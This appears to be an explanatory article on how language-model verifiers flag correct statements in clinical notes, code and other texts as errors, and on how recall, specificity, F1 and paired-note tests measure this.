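# Over-criticism by language-model verifiers: correct statements flagged as errors, and what this costs in clinical settings

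## What is over-criticism, and how is it measured?

Over-criticism is the tendency of a verifier, a large language model that judges whether the statements in a text are correct, to flag correct statements as errors. Researchers have tested verifiers on doctors' notes, radiology reports and summaries written by other language models, and a chain of clinics in Nairobi uses one during patient visits. Over-criticism is a less visible failure than missing a dangerous mistake, but a clinician or a piece of software has to deal with every objection. A verifier can catch every error in a document by objecting to everything in it, so the number of errors caught isn't enough to judge whether the verifier is any good.

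### A summary with ten claims

Suppose a language model drafts a discharge summary for a woman treated for pneumonia, and software splits the draft into ten claims, each a single checkable statement. Her medical record supports nine of them. The other claim, that she takes the blood thinner apixaban once a day, is wrong because her record lists two doses a day.

| Claim in the summary | Truth | Verifier |
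|---|---|---|
| The patient is a 71-year-old woman. | correct | no flag |
| She came to hospital with a cough and fever. | correct | no flag |
| A chest X-ray showed pneumonia in the right lung. | correct | no flag |
| She once had a mild rash after taking penicillin. | correct | no flag |
| She received ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, for five days. | correct | flag |
| Her doctors paused metformin, a diabetes drug, on admission. | correct | flag |
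| Her kidney function was normal at discharge. | correct | no flag |
| She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. | correct | no flag |
| She takes apixaban 5 mg once a day. | wrong | flag |
| She is due another chest X-ray in six weeks. | correct | flag |

A flag is the verifier's verdict that something contains an error. A flag on a correct claim is a false alarm, and a wrong claim without a flag is a missed error. Sorting the ten claims by truth and by verdict gives a two-by-two table:

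| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 1 error caught | 3 false alarms |
| **No flag** | 0 missed errors | 6 claims rightly left alone |

All the basic measures come from these four cells.

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real errors that get a flag: 1 of 1, or 100%.
- Specificity is the share of correct claims that the verifier leaves alone: 6 of 9, or 67%.
- Precision, which doctors know as positive predictive value, is the share of flags that mark a real error: 1 of 4, or 25%.
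- The flag rate is the share of all claims that get a flag: 4 of 10, or 40%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.40.

Specificity is the most direct measure of over-criticism. Precision matters more to the person reading the flags, but it also depends on prevalence, the share of claims that are wrong. The flag rate is useful when nobody has sorted the flags into true and false. If one claim in ten is wrong and the verifier flags four in ten, at least three of every four flags must be false alarms.

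F1 needs more careful interpretation because its formula leaves out the six correct claims that the verifier didn't flag. If half the notes in a set contain an error and a verifier flags every note, its recall is 1, its precision is 1/2, and its F1 is 2/3. That score looks respectable, even though the verifier hasn't distinguished notes with errors from notes without them. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) use this case in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* to argue for also testing verifiers on matched pairs of notes that differ only in the error. Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, by favoring a verifier that flags too little. The verifier in the ten-claim example is right about 7 claims, but one that never flagged anything would be right about 9.

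### What clinical verifiers check, and what counts as correct

The example used the patient's record as the standard for what is true. Other standards are in use, and an objection that is a false alarm under one can be fair under another.

Some verifiers look for errors in a note using only medical knowledge. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 3,848 clinical texts. Most began as medical board exam questions, and annotators wrote the right answer into the patient's story to make a correct note, or a wrong answer to make a faulty one. For example, the correct note about a newborn with an injured collarbone has staff pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt, because that was the exam's answer. The other 488 texts are real hospital notes, and medical students put errors into half of them. A "correct" note here is therefore one that agrees with the exam key or that nobody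 altered. Two doctors who took the test agreed with the labels on whether a note contained an error 80% and 72% of the time, which suggests that competent readers can dispute a fair number of them.

Other verifiers compare claims with a document. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested with Llama 3.1 70B, that splits a hospital summary into claims, retrieves related facts from the patient's electronic record, and labels each claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. A claim therefore counts as correct if the record supports it, which isn't quite the same as being true. Records contain old misdiagnoses, which VeriFact treats as facts. A doctor may also write down something learned at the bedside that appears in no earlier note, so the right label for that true statement is Not Addressed. Clinicians also find such cases hard. On claims that at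 least one of three clinicians had marked Not Supported, their agreement was only 31% to 34%.

The document can also be a transcript of the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, first checked whether notes written by clinicians could serve as the standard, and found that all 98 they audited differed materially from their transcripts. They therefore repaired the notes using lists of facts drawn from the transcripts. The resulting "clean" notes are complete relative to those lists, but not necessarily to everything the patient and doctor discussed. When the document is a clinical guideline, the standard can be an exact number. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), expert reviewers marked a claim wrong because it defined a fast heart rhythm as at least 175 beats per minute instead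 of the guideline's 170.

A third kind of work is proofreading, in which the verifier looks for slips and contradictions inside one report, such as a finding that is on the left side in one place and on the right in the conclusion. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, inserted 397 errors into 100 radiology reports, left 20 reports unaltered, and gave all 120 to the June 2024 versions of four models. Three readers first checked the texts for other errors, and then only the inserted ones counted. Some of these were mistakes of interpretation, so the models also needed some medical knowledge. Across 80 readings of the unaltered reports, the models raised one false alarm, when Llama 3-70b suggested changing a vertebra from S1 to L1. That is a very good result, but each model read only 20 error-free reports, and a model with a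 true false-alarm rate of 10% would still raise no false alarms in 20 reports about an eighth of the time.

The Nairobi clinics use a verifier to check decisions while the patient is still there. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the clinics' tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finishes a key field in the electronic record, such as diagnosis or medications, the model reviews the visit so far and returns green (no concern), yellow (advice the clinician may open or ignore) or red (a pop-up the clinician has to acknowledge). There is no reference text to check a decision against, so errors were measured by physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They rated each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. What is correct also depends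 on the clinic. In early testing the tool raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history, which the clinic's own team thought "not unreasonable". But acting on all of them would have changed how the clinic worked too much, so the team relaxed the threshold.

It is also hard to fill in all four cells of the table in live use, because someone has to review the cases that raised no alert. A later randomized trial of the same tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) had an expert panel judge 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The panel rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. This is close to a measure of precision for red alerts, but it doesn't measure recall or specificity. The cardiology study instead had experts review 100 claims that its verifier had accepted. Five were wrong,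 and the study estimates a "miss rate" of 3.2% for all accepted claims. This rate is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, though it could be misread as the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepted. It also doesn't measure how many correct claims the verifier rejected.

### Counting claims, notes or visits

The ten claims in the earlier example all come from one summary. If we count by summary, recall is 100%, because the summary contains an error and the verifier flagged it. The false alarms drop out of the count, because only flagging a summary with no errors would be a false alarm.

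A verifier that rarely flags correct claims can still flag many error-free documents. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one claim in an error-free note of ten claims is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. With thirty claims it is 60%, so the verifier's specificity is 97% by claim but 40% by note. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain notes, which would lower the 26% and 60% figures somewhat.

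Scoring by note can also count a false alarm as a success. Ben Abacha and colleagues scored each model on whether it detected that a note contained an error, and separately on whether it identified the right sentence. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% on notes and 24% on sentences. An error-free note counts the same way in both scores, so the gap, more than a quarter of the test, should consist of faulty notes that the model rightly flagged while pointing to a correct sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model at the time, scored 70% and 66%.

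The prevalence of errors also depends on the unit being graded. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded language models' mathematical solutions step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The number of claims in a text also depends on how it is divided. VeriFact's test texts yield 4,182 claims when split into sentences and 9,108 when a language model breaks them into the smallest statements it can.

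Some studies use different units for errors and for false alarms. Salam and colleagues count individual errors (GPT-4o found 348 of 397) but calculate the false-alarm rate on unaltered reports per reading of a whole report. The choice of unit can change a rate considerably. The Nairobi clinics logged more than 8,000 model calls a day for a little over 1,000 visits, or about eight calls per visit. Early in the study, 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool began with a red result in at least one category. If each of those visits had only one red result, the rate across all calls would be under 6%.

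### When "positive" means correct

In medicine a positive test is one that finds something wrong, and clinical studies of verifiers mostly follow that habit: positive means "error found". Much of the research on over-criticism comes from other fields with the opposite habit. In mathematics, and in training by reward, where a verifier scores a model's answers and the model learns from the scores, the positive verdict is "this answer is correct". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such training, define a false positive as a reward for a wrong response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) has the same definitions. The terms translate as follows:

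| Meaning | Clinical error detection | Mathematics and training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on a correct item | false positive | false negative |
| Wrong item that passes | false negative | false positive |
| Share of wrong items caught | recall, sensitivity | true negative rate |
| Share of correct items left alone | specificity | true positive rate, recall |

The last row causes the most confusion. Gupta and Joshi report an average "recall" of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based checkers of mathematical answers, meaning that the checkers accept around nine correct answers in ten. A reader with a medical background would think they catch around nine errors in ten. Similarly, the "false negatives" in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) are proofs labelled correct that the verifier rejected, which are apparent false alarms. The same confusion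 can arise in the medical literature. Chung and colleagues report sensitivity separately for each of VeriFact's labels, and sensitivity for "Supported" is the share of supported claims that the system does not flag.

The name "F1" also refers to two different measures. Pandit and colleagues use a "Balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct items and the accuracy on wrong ones. They note that ProcessBench, an earlier mathematics benchmark, calls this simply "F1". In the ten-claim example those accuracies are 6/9 and 1, so the Balanced F1 is 0.80, twice the ordinary F1 of 0.40. A verifier that flagged all ten claims would have a Balanced F1 of zero but an ordinary F1 of about 0.18.

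### Refusals and suggestions

Studies differ in how they count a verifier's refusal to judge a claim. Suppose that in the example the verifier had answered "cannot tell" for two of the three correct claims that it flagged. Specificity is then 8 of 9 if a refusal counts as no flag, 6 of 7 if refusals are excluded, and 6 of 9 if a refusal counts as a flag. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), which tests a system for checking spoken legal and clinical claims on a local device, avoids this problem by reporting coverage, the share of claims that received a definite verdict, separately from the serious errors among those verdicts. The separation matters because its more accurate configurations gave definite verdicts more often but also made more of these errors. When an answer is too garbled to contain a verdict, Zhang and Beheshti leave the affected pair out of the pairwise score, then check that these exclusions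 haven't skewed the result.

VeriFact's "Not Addressed" label is for claims the record has no information about. The system tended to label claims "Not Supported" where clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed", so it reported missing information as a contradiction. For summaries written by clinicians, merging the two labels raised agreement with the clinicians' verdicts by 10% to 15%. The confusion matters if it leads readers to treat a claim as an error, because a claim that is only missing from the record may not need correcting.

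Suggestions about style also resemble over-criticism. In the radiology test, Mixtral 8x22b proposed giving the size of a kidney stone in centimetres rather than millimetres, to match the rest of the report, and GPT-4o wanted measurements of a hernia in additional planes. Both models marked these as recommendations, so Salam and colleagues didn't count them as false alarms. The remark about centimetres would have been a false alarm if the model had listed it as an error. AI Consult marks advice in yellow and danger in red, but yellow still means a "moderate" concern about the clinician's work. A study that counts yellow alerts as flags will therefore find more over-criticism in the same tool than a study that counts only red ones.

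## How can a verifier catch nearly every error and still not tell right from wrong?

A verifier's recall depends both on how well it can tell wrong text from correct text and on how readily it flags text as wrong. Signal detection theory, which the psychologists David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, measures these separately. A verifier that flags almost everything can have very high recall with almost no ability to tell wrong text from correct text.

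### Discrimination and readiness to flag

A verifier can be modeled as scoring each note for how suspicious it looks and flagging notes that score above a threshold. Notes with errors tend to score higher than correct notes, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold makes the verifier catch more errors and flag more correct notes, without changing its ability to tell the two groups apart.

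In its simplest form the theory treats each group's scores as a bell curve, with the same spread for both. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the verifier's discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"). The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the verifier flags readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the usual formulas:

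d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the verifier flags, or 1 minus specificity. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. With the threshold at the midpoint, a d′ of 0 gives 50% recall and 50% specificity, the same as guessing. A d′ of 1 gives 69% for both, 2 gives 84%, and 3 gives 93%.

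The models Zhang and Beheshti tested in August 2026 included Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, and Qwen 3-32B, a larger one from Alibaba. Gemma flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors, but its specificity was 7.2%, so it also flagged 92.8% of the correct notes. Its d′ is 1.57 − 1.46, or about 0.1, and its c is about −1.5. Qwen caught only 69.4% of the errors, but its specificity was 51.4%. Its d′ is 0.51 − (−0.04), or about 0.5, and its c is −0.2.

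Anyone choosing by recall would pick Gemma, although Qwen is better at telling correct notes from incorrect ones. Both are weak at it. A verifier of almost any ability can reach a recall of 94% if its threshold is low enough, but the share of correct notes it flags will vary widely. The theory predicts that Qwen would flag about 85% of correct notes if its threshold were lowered to match Gemma's recall of 94.2%. A verifier with a d′ of 3 could reach the same recall while flagging about 8%.

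These d′ values use rates averaged over four test sets and four ways of running each model. Because the threshold differs between those runs, averaging usually makes d′ look smaller than it is in a single run. In single runs, Qwen's d′ ranges from about 0.3 on one English test set to about 1.2 on the other. Gemma's single-run values are too noisy to be much use, because when recall is above 99%, one or two notes can change z a lot.

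A setting that moves the threshold can also change discrimination. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three language models over 168,000 trials to see whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, acts like a shift in threshold. Raising the temperature did shift the threshold, but it also improved discrimination, so both need to be calculated each time.

### Pairs of notes that differ by one sentence

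Discrimination can also be separated from readiness to flag by testing the verifier on twins, two notes about the same patient that differ in a single sentence. In one of Zhang and Beheshti's examples, the faulty note gives *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and its correct twin gives *Haemophilus influenzae*. A verifier that flags both notes, or neither, hasn't distinguished the faulty one from the correct one.

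They tested 15 open-weight models, meaning models that a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The models had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and five had extra medical training. The notes came from four test sets in three languages:

- 286 English pairs from MEDEC, the set built from medical exam questions.
- 104 English and 100 Chinese pairs from MedErrBench, which also starts from exam questions. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedErrBench*, kept the right answer and one wrong option picked at random, then had language models write each into a version of the note. Two clinicians reviewed every case.
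- 190 Japanese pairs from a set called MedRECT. These share only 105 correct notes, so one troublesome note can spoil several pairs.

Each model read one note at a time and never saw the twins together. Zhang and Beheshti used a neutral prompt and a more cautious one, each with and without randomness in the output, which made 240 runs in all. A pair can turn out in four ways:

| | Correct note left alone | Correct note flagged |
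|---|---|---|
| **Wrong note flagged** | both correct | both flagged |
| **Wrong note missed** | neither flagged | verdicts reversed |

The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in the top left cell. Tossing a fair coin for each note gives 25%. The rate can't exceed recall or specificity, whichever is lower, because each both-correct pair requires the verifier to catch the error in one note and leave the correct note alone. Gemma 3-4B had a specificity of 7.2%, so its both-correct rate couldn't have been much above 7%.

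Thirteen of the 15 models averaged below 25%. The table gives seven of them, with d′ and c calculated from the averaged rates.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | d′ | c | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 0.5 | −0.2 | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B (medical) | 47.0% | 73.5% | 0.6 | +0.4 | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 61.2% | 56.0% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 23.1% |
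| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 0.4 | −0.2 | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 0.2 | −0.9 | 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 10.9% | 0.0 | −1.2 | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 0.1 | −1.5 | 4.6% |

Mistral 7B is the clearest example, because it caught almost 89% of errors but also flagged just over 89% of correct notes, so its flags carried no information. UltraMedical 70B discriminates about as well as Qwen 3-32B but has the opposite bias, missing more than half of the errors and leaving most correct notes unflagged. In the 27B Gemma models, medical training seems to have improved discrimination and reduced bias. MedGemma has a higher d′ than the general model, a criterion close to neutral, and more than double the both-correct rate.

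Zhang and Beheshti describe the 13 models as falling below random pairwise discrimination. Their scores are below 25%, but that figure is the best that random guessing can do. A verifier that flags 90% of notes at random gets only 9%. Because frequent flagging lowers the score even when a verifier has some real ability to discriminate, a score below 25% does not by itself show that a model can't tell correct notes from incorrect ones.

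The both-correct rate minus the reversed rate equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, because pairs with both statements flagged add equally to recall and false alarms. For Llama 3.1-70B that difference is about 15 points. It judged both statements correctly in 20% of pairs, so it reversed roughly 5%. When it gave the two statements different verdicts, it was right about four times in five, but it gave different verdicts in only a quarter of pairs. Gemma 3-4B did so in about 8%, and was right in slightly more than half of those.

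Models tend to give near-identical notes the same verdict, which lowers every model's score. If a model's two verdicts on a pair were independent, it would get both right at a rate equal to its recall times its specificity. All 60 combinations of model and test set scored below that, at 73% of the expected rate on average. Whatever makes a case look suspicious to the model is probably in the text that the two notes share.

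Ben Abacha and colleagues didn't score their two doctors on pairs, but the doctors' accuracy was 80% and 72%. If that accuracy applied equally to wrong and correct notes, and each doctor's verdicts on twins were independent, the doctors would judge both notes in a pair correctly about 63% and 51% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the doctors also read real hospital notes, and any link between a doctor's verdicts on twins would lower these rates.

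Zhang and Beheshti also ran one proprietary model, the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, on the MEDEC pairs. Its both-correct rate was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model on that set. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 0.69, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1. GPT-5 mini did much better than the models in the table but still failed on more than half of the pairs.

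### Why F1 rewards flagging everything

The verifier that earns an F1 of 2/3 by flagging every note has a both-correct rate of zero. The same problem affects less extreme verifiers. Suppose a verifier pays no attention to the text and flags a fixed share of notes at random:

| Share flagged at random | F1 | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 9% |
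| 100% | 0.67 | 0% |

F1 keeps rising with the flag rate even though the verifier cannot tell errors from correct statements, because precision stays at 50% while recall rises with every extra flag. The both-correct rate, by contrast, falls when the verifier flags either too many statements or too few.

In the study, Gemma 3-4B flagged all 208 notes in the English MedErrBench set under the neutral prompt and scored an F1 of 0.667. In the MEDEC set, 311 of the 597 notes contain errors, so flagging every note gives an F1 of 0.685. Gemma's four runs on that set scored between 0.675 and 0.689, while GPT-5 mini scored 0.66. Choosing a verifier by F1 would have favored Gemma, even though its both-correct rate on MEDEC was 5.5% and GPT-5 mini's was 42.3%.

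Across the 60 combinations of model and test set, the flag rate had a correlation of +0.85 with F1 and −0.49 with the both-correct rate. The correlation between the two scores themselves was close to zero, at −0.06. But that average covers quite different results:

| Test set | Flag rate and F1 | Flag rate and both-correct rate | F1 and both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC, English | +0.95 | −0.86 | −0.66 |
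| MedErrBench, English | +0.41 | −0.74 | +0.31 |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | +0.91 | −0.53 | −0.14 |
| MedRECT, Japanese | +0.96 | −0.48 | −0.23 |

On MEDEC, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates. The exception is the English half of MedErrBench, where two of the top three models by F1 were also in the top three by both-correct rate. The better models also discriminated better on this set than on any other. That fits the theory, because F1 starts to reflect how well models discriminate once they discriminate well enough. Zhang and Beheshti also note that a habit of flagging can inflate F1 only slightly when balanced accuracy is around 90%. In their runs, balanced accuracy was between 45% and 71%.

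Most of these models flagged too much, so flagging less usually helped them, which explains the negative correlations between flag rate and both-correct rate. Among models that flag too little, the correlation would be positive.

### Quoting the right sentence in both notes

Zhang and Beheshti asked each model to quote the suspected error before giving its verdict. For pairs in which a model flagged both notes, they then checked whether the quoted text overlapped with the sentence that differs between the two notes.

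On the MEDEC pairs, models quoted the faulty sentence from the faulty note 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for picking a sentence at random. In 38% of the pairs, they quoted both the faulty sentence and its counterpart in the correct note, and called both wrong. In the example above, that would mean objecting to *Streptococcus* in the faulty note and to *Haemophilus* in the correct one. In only 18% of the pairs did they quote neither sentence. A second method, which matched quotations to sentences by numerical similarity in meaning, gave 65% to 67% instead of 69%.

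Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can locate the relevant text but can't judge it. The models do seem unable to judge it, but it is less certain that they can locate it, since a model could pick the right sentence without detecting anything odd in it. The MEDEC prompt specified that any error would concern a diagnosis, management, medication, treatment or causal organism, and many of these short notes have only one or two sentences of that kind. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that prominent medical terms may account for some of the result. On the Japanese notes, which have more complicated sentences, the rate of picking the right sentence fell to 42%, against 10% for a random pick.

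Anyone reading the flags faces the same difficulty under either explanation. A flag looks well founded when it quotes the most important sentence in the note, but these models also quoted that sentence when they flagged correct notes.

### The same model under another prompt or in another language

The cautious prompt told models to prefer "no error" when a note was incomplete or ambiguous. On MEDEC, without randomness in the output, it cut Llama 3.1-70B's flag rate from 70% to 19%. Recall fell from 78% to 26%, and specificity rose from 39% to 87%. The model's ability to distinguish notes with errors from correct ones barely changed (d′ was 0.50 with the neutral prompt and 0.49 with the cautious one), but its criterion for flagging a note rose from −0.5 to +0.9. Seven of the 15 models went from flagging at least 60% of notes to flagging fewer than 40% on at least one test set when the prompt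 changed. Whether cautious prompts are a useful remedy depends on how much harm false alarms and missed errors cause.

Such shifts also affect the both-correct rate. On the English MedErrBench pairs, Llama 3.1-70B scored from 9% to 45%, depending on how Zhang and Beheshti ran it. It scored 9% with the neutral prompt, where it flagged more than nine in ten notes and so could get both notes right in only a small share of pairs. A low both-correct rate can therefore mean poor discrimination or a badly placed threshold, and telling which requires recall and specificity. Even so, at least 13 of the 15 models scored below 25% under either prompt.

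Flag rates also differed between languages. The English and Chinese MedErrBench sets are the easiest to compare because exactly half of the notes in each contain errors. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 78% of the English notes and 41% of the Chinese ones, while UltraMedical 70B flagged 59% and 20%, respectively. Testing either model in English would therefore give a hospital a poor idea of how it behaves in Chinese.

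Language may not be the whole cause, though. Ma and colleagues took the notes from American and Chinese licensing exams, and neither set is a translation of the other, so the sets may differ in more than language. Llama 3.1-70B also flagged only 50% of the MEDEC notes, which are in English too. Zhang and Beheshti count a flag rate of 60% or more as a bias towards finding errors, but 64% of the Japanese notes are wrong, so they would count even a perfect verifier as biased.

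### Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones

Researchers had already seen the link between false alarms and high recall in computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and trained to critique Python programs. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated each critique of the code on whether it caught the hidden bug and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints.

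Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real one. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the hidden ones. Listing more complaints in a written critique has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging an error in a yes-or-no verdict.

McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their system produced 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real problems and more spurious ones. They said they didn't know which setting would be best for the people using the critiques.

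Training had a different effect from adjusting the bonus. CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall on bugs that people had previously found than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. This indicates better discrimination, because a lower threshold would normally have raised recall at the expense of precision. People working with CriticGPT were thorough while inventing few bugs, a combination that the model alone could not match at any setting.

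### What paired tests of stronger models show

None of the strongest models of 2026 seems to have a published both-correct rate on clinical notes. The closest available result is for GPT-5 mini, a small model from the previous year, and it comes from two runs on one test set. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included MEDEC among its 30 medical benchmarks and tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But its main ranking averages how often each model beats the others, and readers can't calculate recall, specificity or a paired score from that average.

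In August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran a paired test on MEDEC with a model from OpenAI's GPT family, which they limited to short answers without extended reasoning. The model scored each text from 0 to 10 eight times, and they compared the average scores of 156 faulty texts with those of their corrected versions. The faulty text got the lower score in 83% of pairs, with ties counting as half. Chance on this measure is 50%, so the figure can't be compared with Zhang and Beheshti's percentages. It measures only whether the model ranks each pair correctly, regardless of the threshold for flagging an error.

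The threshold mattered a great deal in practice. Fox and colleagues compared two prompts that were identical except that one also asked whether the note was complete:

| | Narrower prompt | Wider prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts flagged | 87.8% | 96.8% |
| Correct texts flagged | 52.8% | 72.9% |

The verifier separated correct texts from incorrect ones almost equally well with either prompt, although the top row alone makes the wider prompt look better. Its discrimination, measured independently of the threshold, was 0.80 and 0.81 for the two versions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Fox and colleagues set the threshold so that each version flagged 10% of correct texts, both caught the same share of errors, about half.

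Given these rates, the both-correct rate must be at least recall plus specificity minus 1, and at most the smaller of recall and specificity. If the model flagged the corrected twins as often as the other correct texts, the wider prompt's both-correct rate would be between 24% and 27%. That is about what coin tosses would achieve, even though the model usually ranks the twins in the right order.

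The closest thing to a paired test of recent frontier models is *Beyond Accuracy*, in which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, to review an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct version and one that broke exactly one of the customer's requirements, and the customer reviews shown always revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the assistant claimed to have made.

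Across the five models, recall was 99% without such an account and 100% with a detailed one, while the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Chen and colleagues calculated that d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7 and c from −0.9 to −1.6. The models had become more inclined to flag statements as errors, but no worse at telling errors from correct statements. The d′ values are approximate because z has no finite value at 100%, so the calculation needs a correction.

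The two Claude models were steadier than the others, but they still rejected 22% and 26% of correct recommendations without an account, and 30% and 37% with the most elaborate account. Since they caught nearly every error, their both-correct rates must have been close to their specificity, roughly 63% to 78%. These figures come from a version of the task that left out which restaurant each review described, and adding that information reduced false alarms. The both-correct rates are far above any in the clinical study, but spotting a visible conflict with a customer's budget is much easier than judging a treatment.

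Stronger models may well do better on clinical pairs. A model with 90% balanced accuracy on a set of pairs must judge both members correctly in at least 80% of them, whatever its threshold. Developers who already run MEDEC could settle much of the question without a special study, by publishing recall and specificity separately.

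## Which correct statements get flagged, and why?

Verifiers tend to flag correct statements when the prompt assumes that something is wrong, when the source supports a statement without repeating every detail, when the evidence is missing or newer than the model's training data, or when software has separated the statement from the context that made it true. Experiments support the explanations based on prompts, missing evidence and lost context. The evidence on unrepeated details comes mostly from people reviewing verifiers' mistakes, which is a weaker test of cause. Much of this research used computer code, citations or scientific papers, so the size of each effect in clinical notes is less certain.

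### Prompts that assume a fault

Asking a model to explain and fix the errors in a text implies that the text has errors. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested whether such requests change the model's verdict. They gave three models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with its reference solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, such as why the code fell short, and the longest asked for both an explanation and, if the answer was no, corrected code. The solutions were all supposed to be correct, so every "no" counted as a false alarm. The table gives each model's specificity, which is the share of programs it accepted.

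| Model | Task set | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 63.7% | 38.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 62.5% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 66.5% | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 72.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
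| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 56.9% | 66.1% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QuixBugs | 80.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |

GPT-4o rejected 48% of the HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and 89% with the longest. The effect was much smaller in the other two models, although Jin and Chen describe a consistent decline across models. Gemini's acceptance rate fell 6 percentage points on HumanEval and did not fall on QuixBugs, while Claude's rose 9 points on MBPP when it had to explain its verdict.

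The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. If GPT-4o answered in that order, the request alone changed its verdict, before it had written any reasoning. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause either. Jin and Chen also tried a long prompt that asked the model to describe what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two, without asking for a fix. With that prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the HumanEval programs. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong. But the programs were the same under every prompt, so faulty solutions can't explain the fall from 52% to 11%.

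Jin and Chen tested only correct code, so their results can't show whether the longer prompts made GPT-4o worse at judging code or just more likely to flag it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) measured both false alarms and missed errors in five models. Asking for explanations and fixes sharply increased false alarms but reduced missed errors. A lower threshold for flagging would have this effect, and Fox and colleagues saw the same pattern when they widened their prompt for clinical notes.

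Some prompts for checking medical text encourage objections more strongly than a request for a fix does. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, used language models to check chatbots' answers to mental health questions. Their prompt for detecting omissions tells the model to be extra careful and to "find the smallest omission that could cause even very low level of harm". Every answer leaves something out, so a model that follows this instruction can object to almost any answer. The model also has to rate the harm and its own confidence, which lets users discard the mildest objections. The prompt could cause false alarms, but Liu and colleagues had no reference verdicts to compare with, so they could not measure how many it caused.

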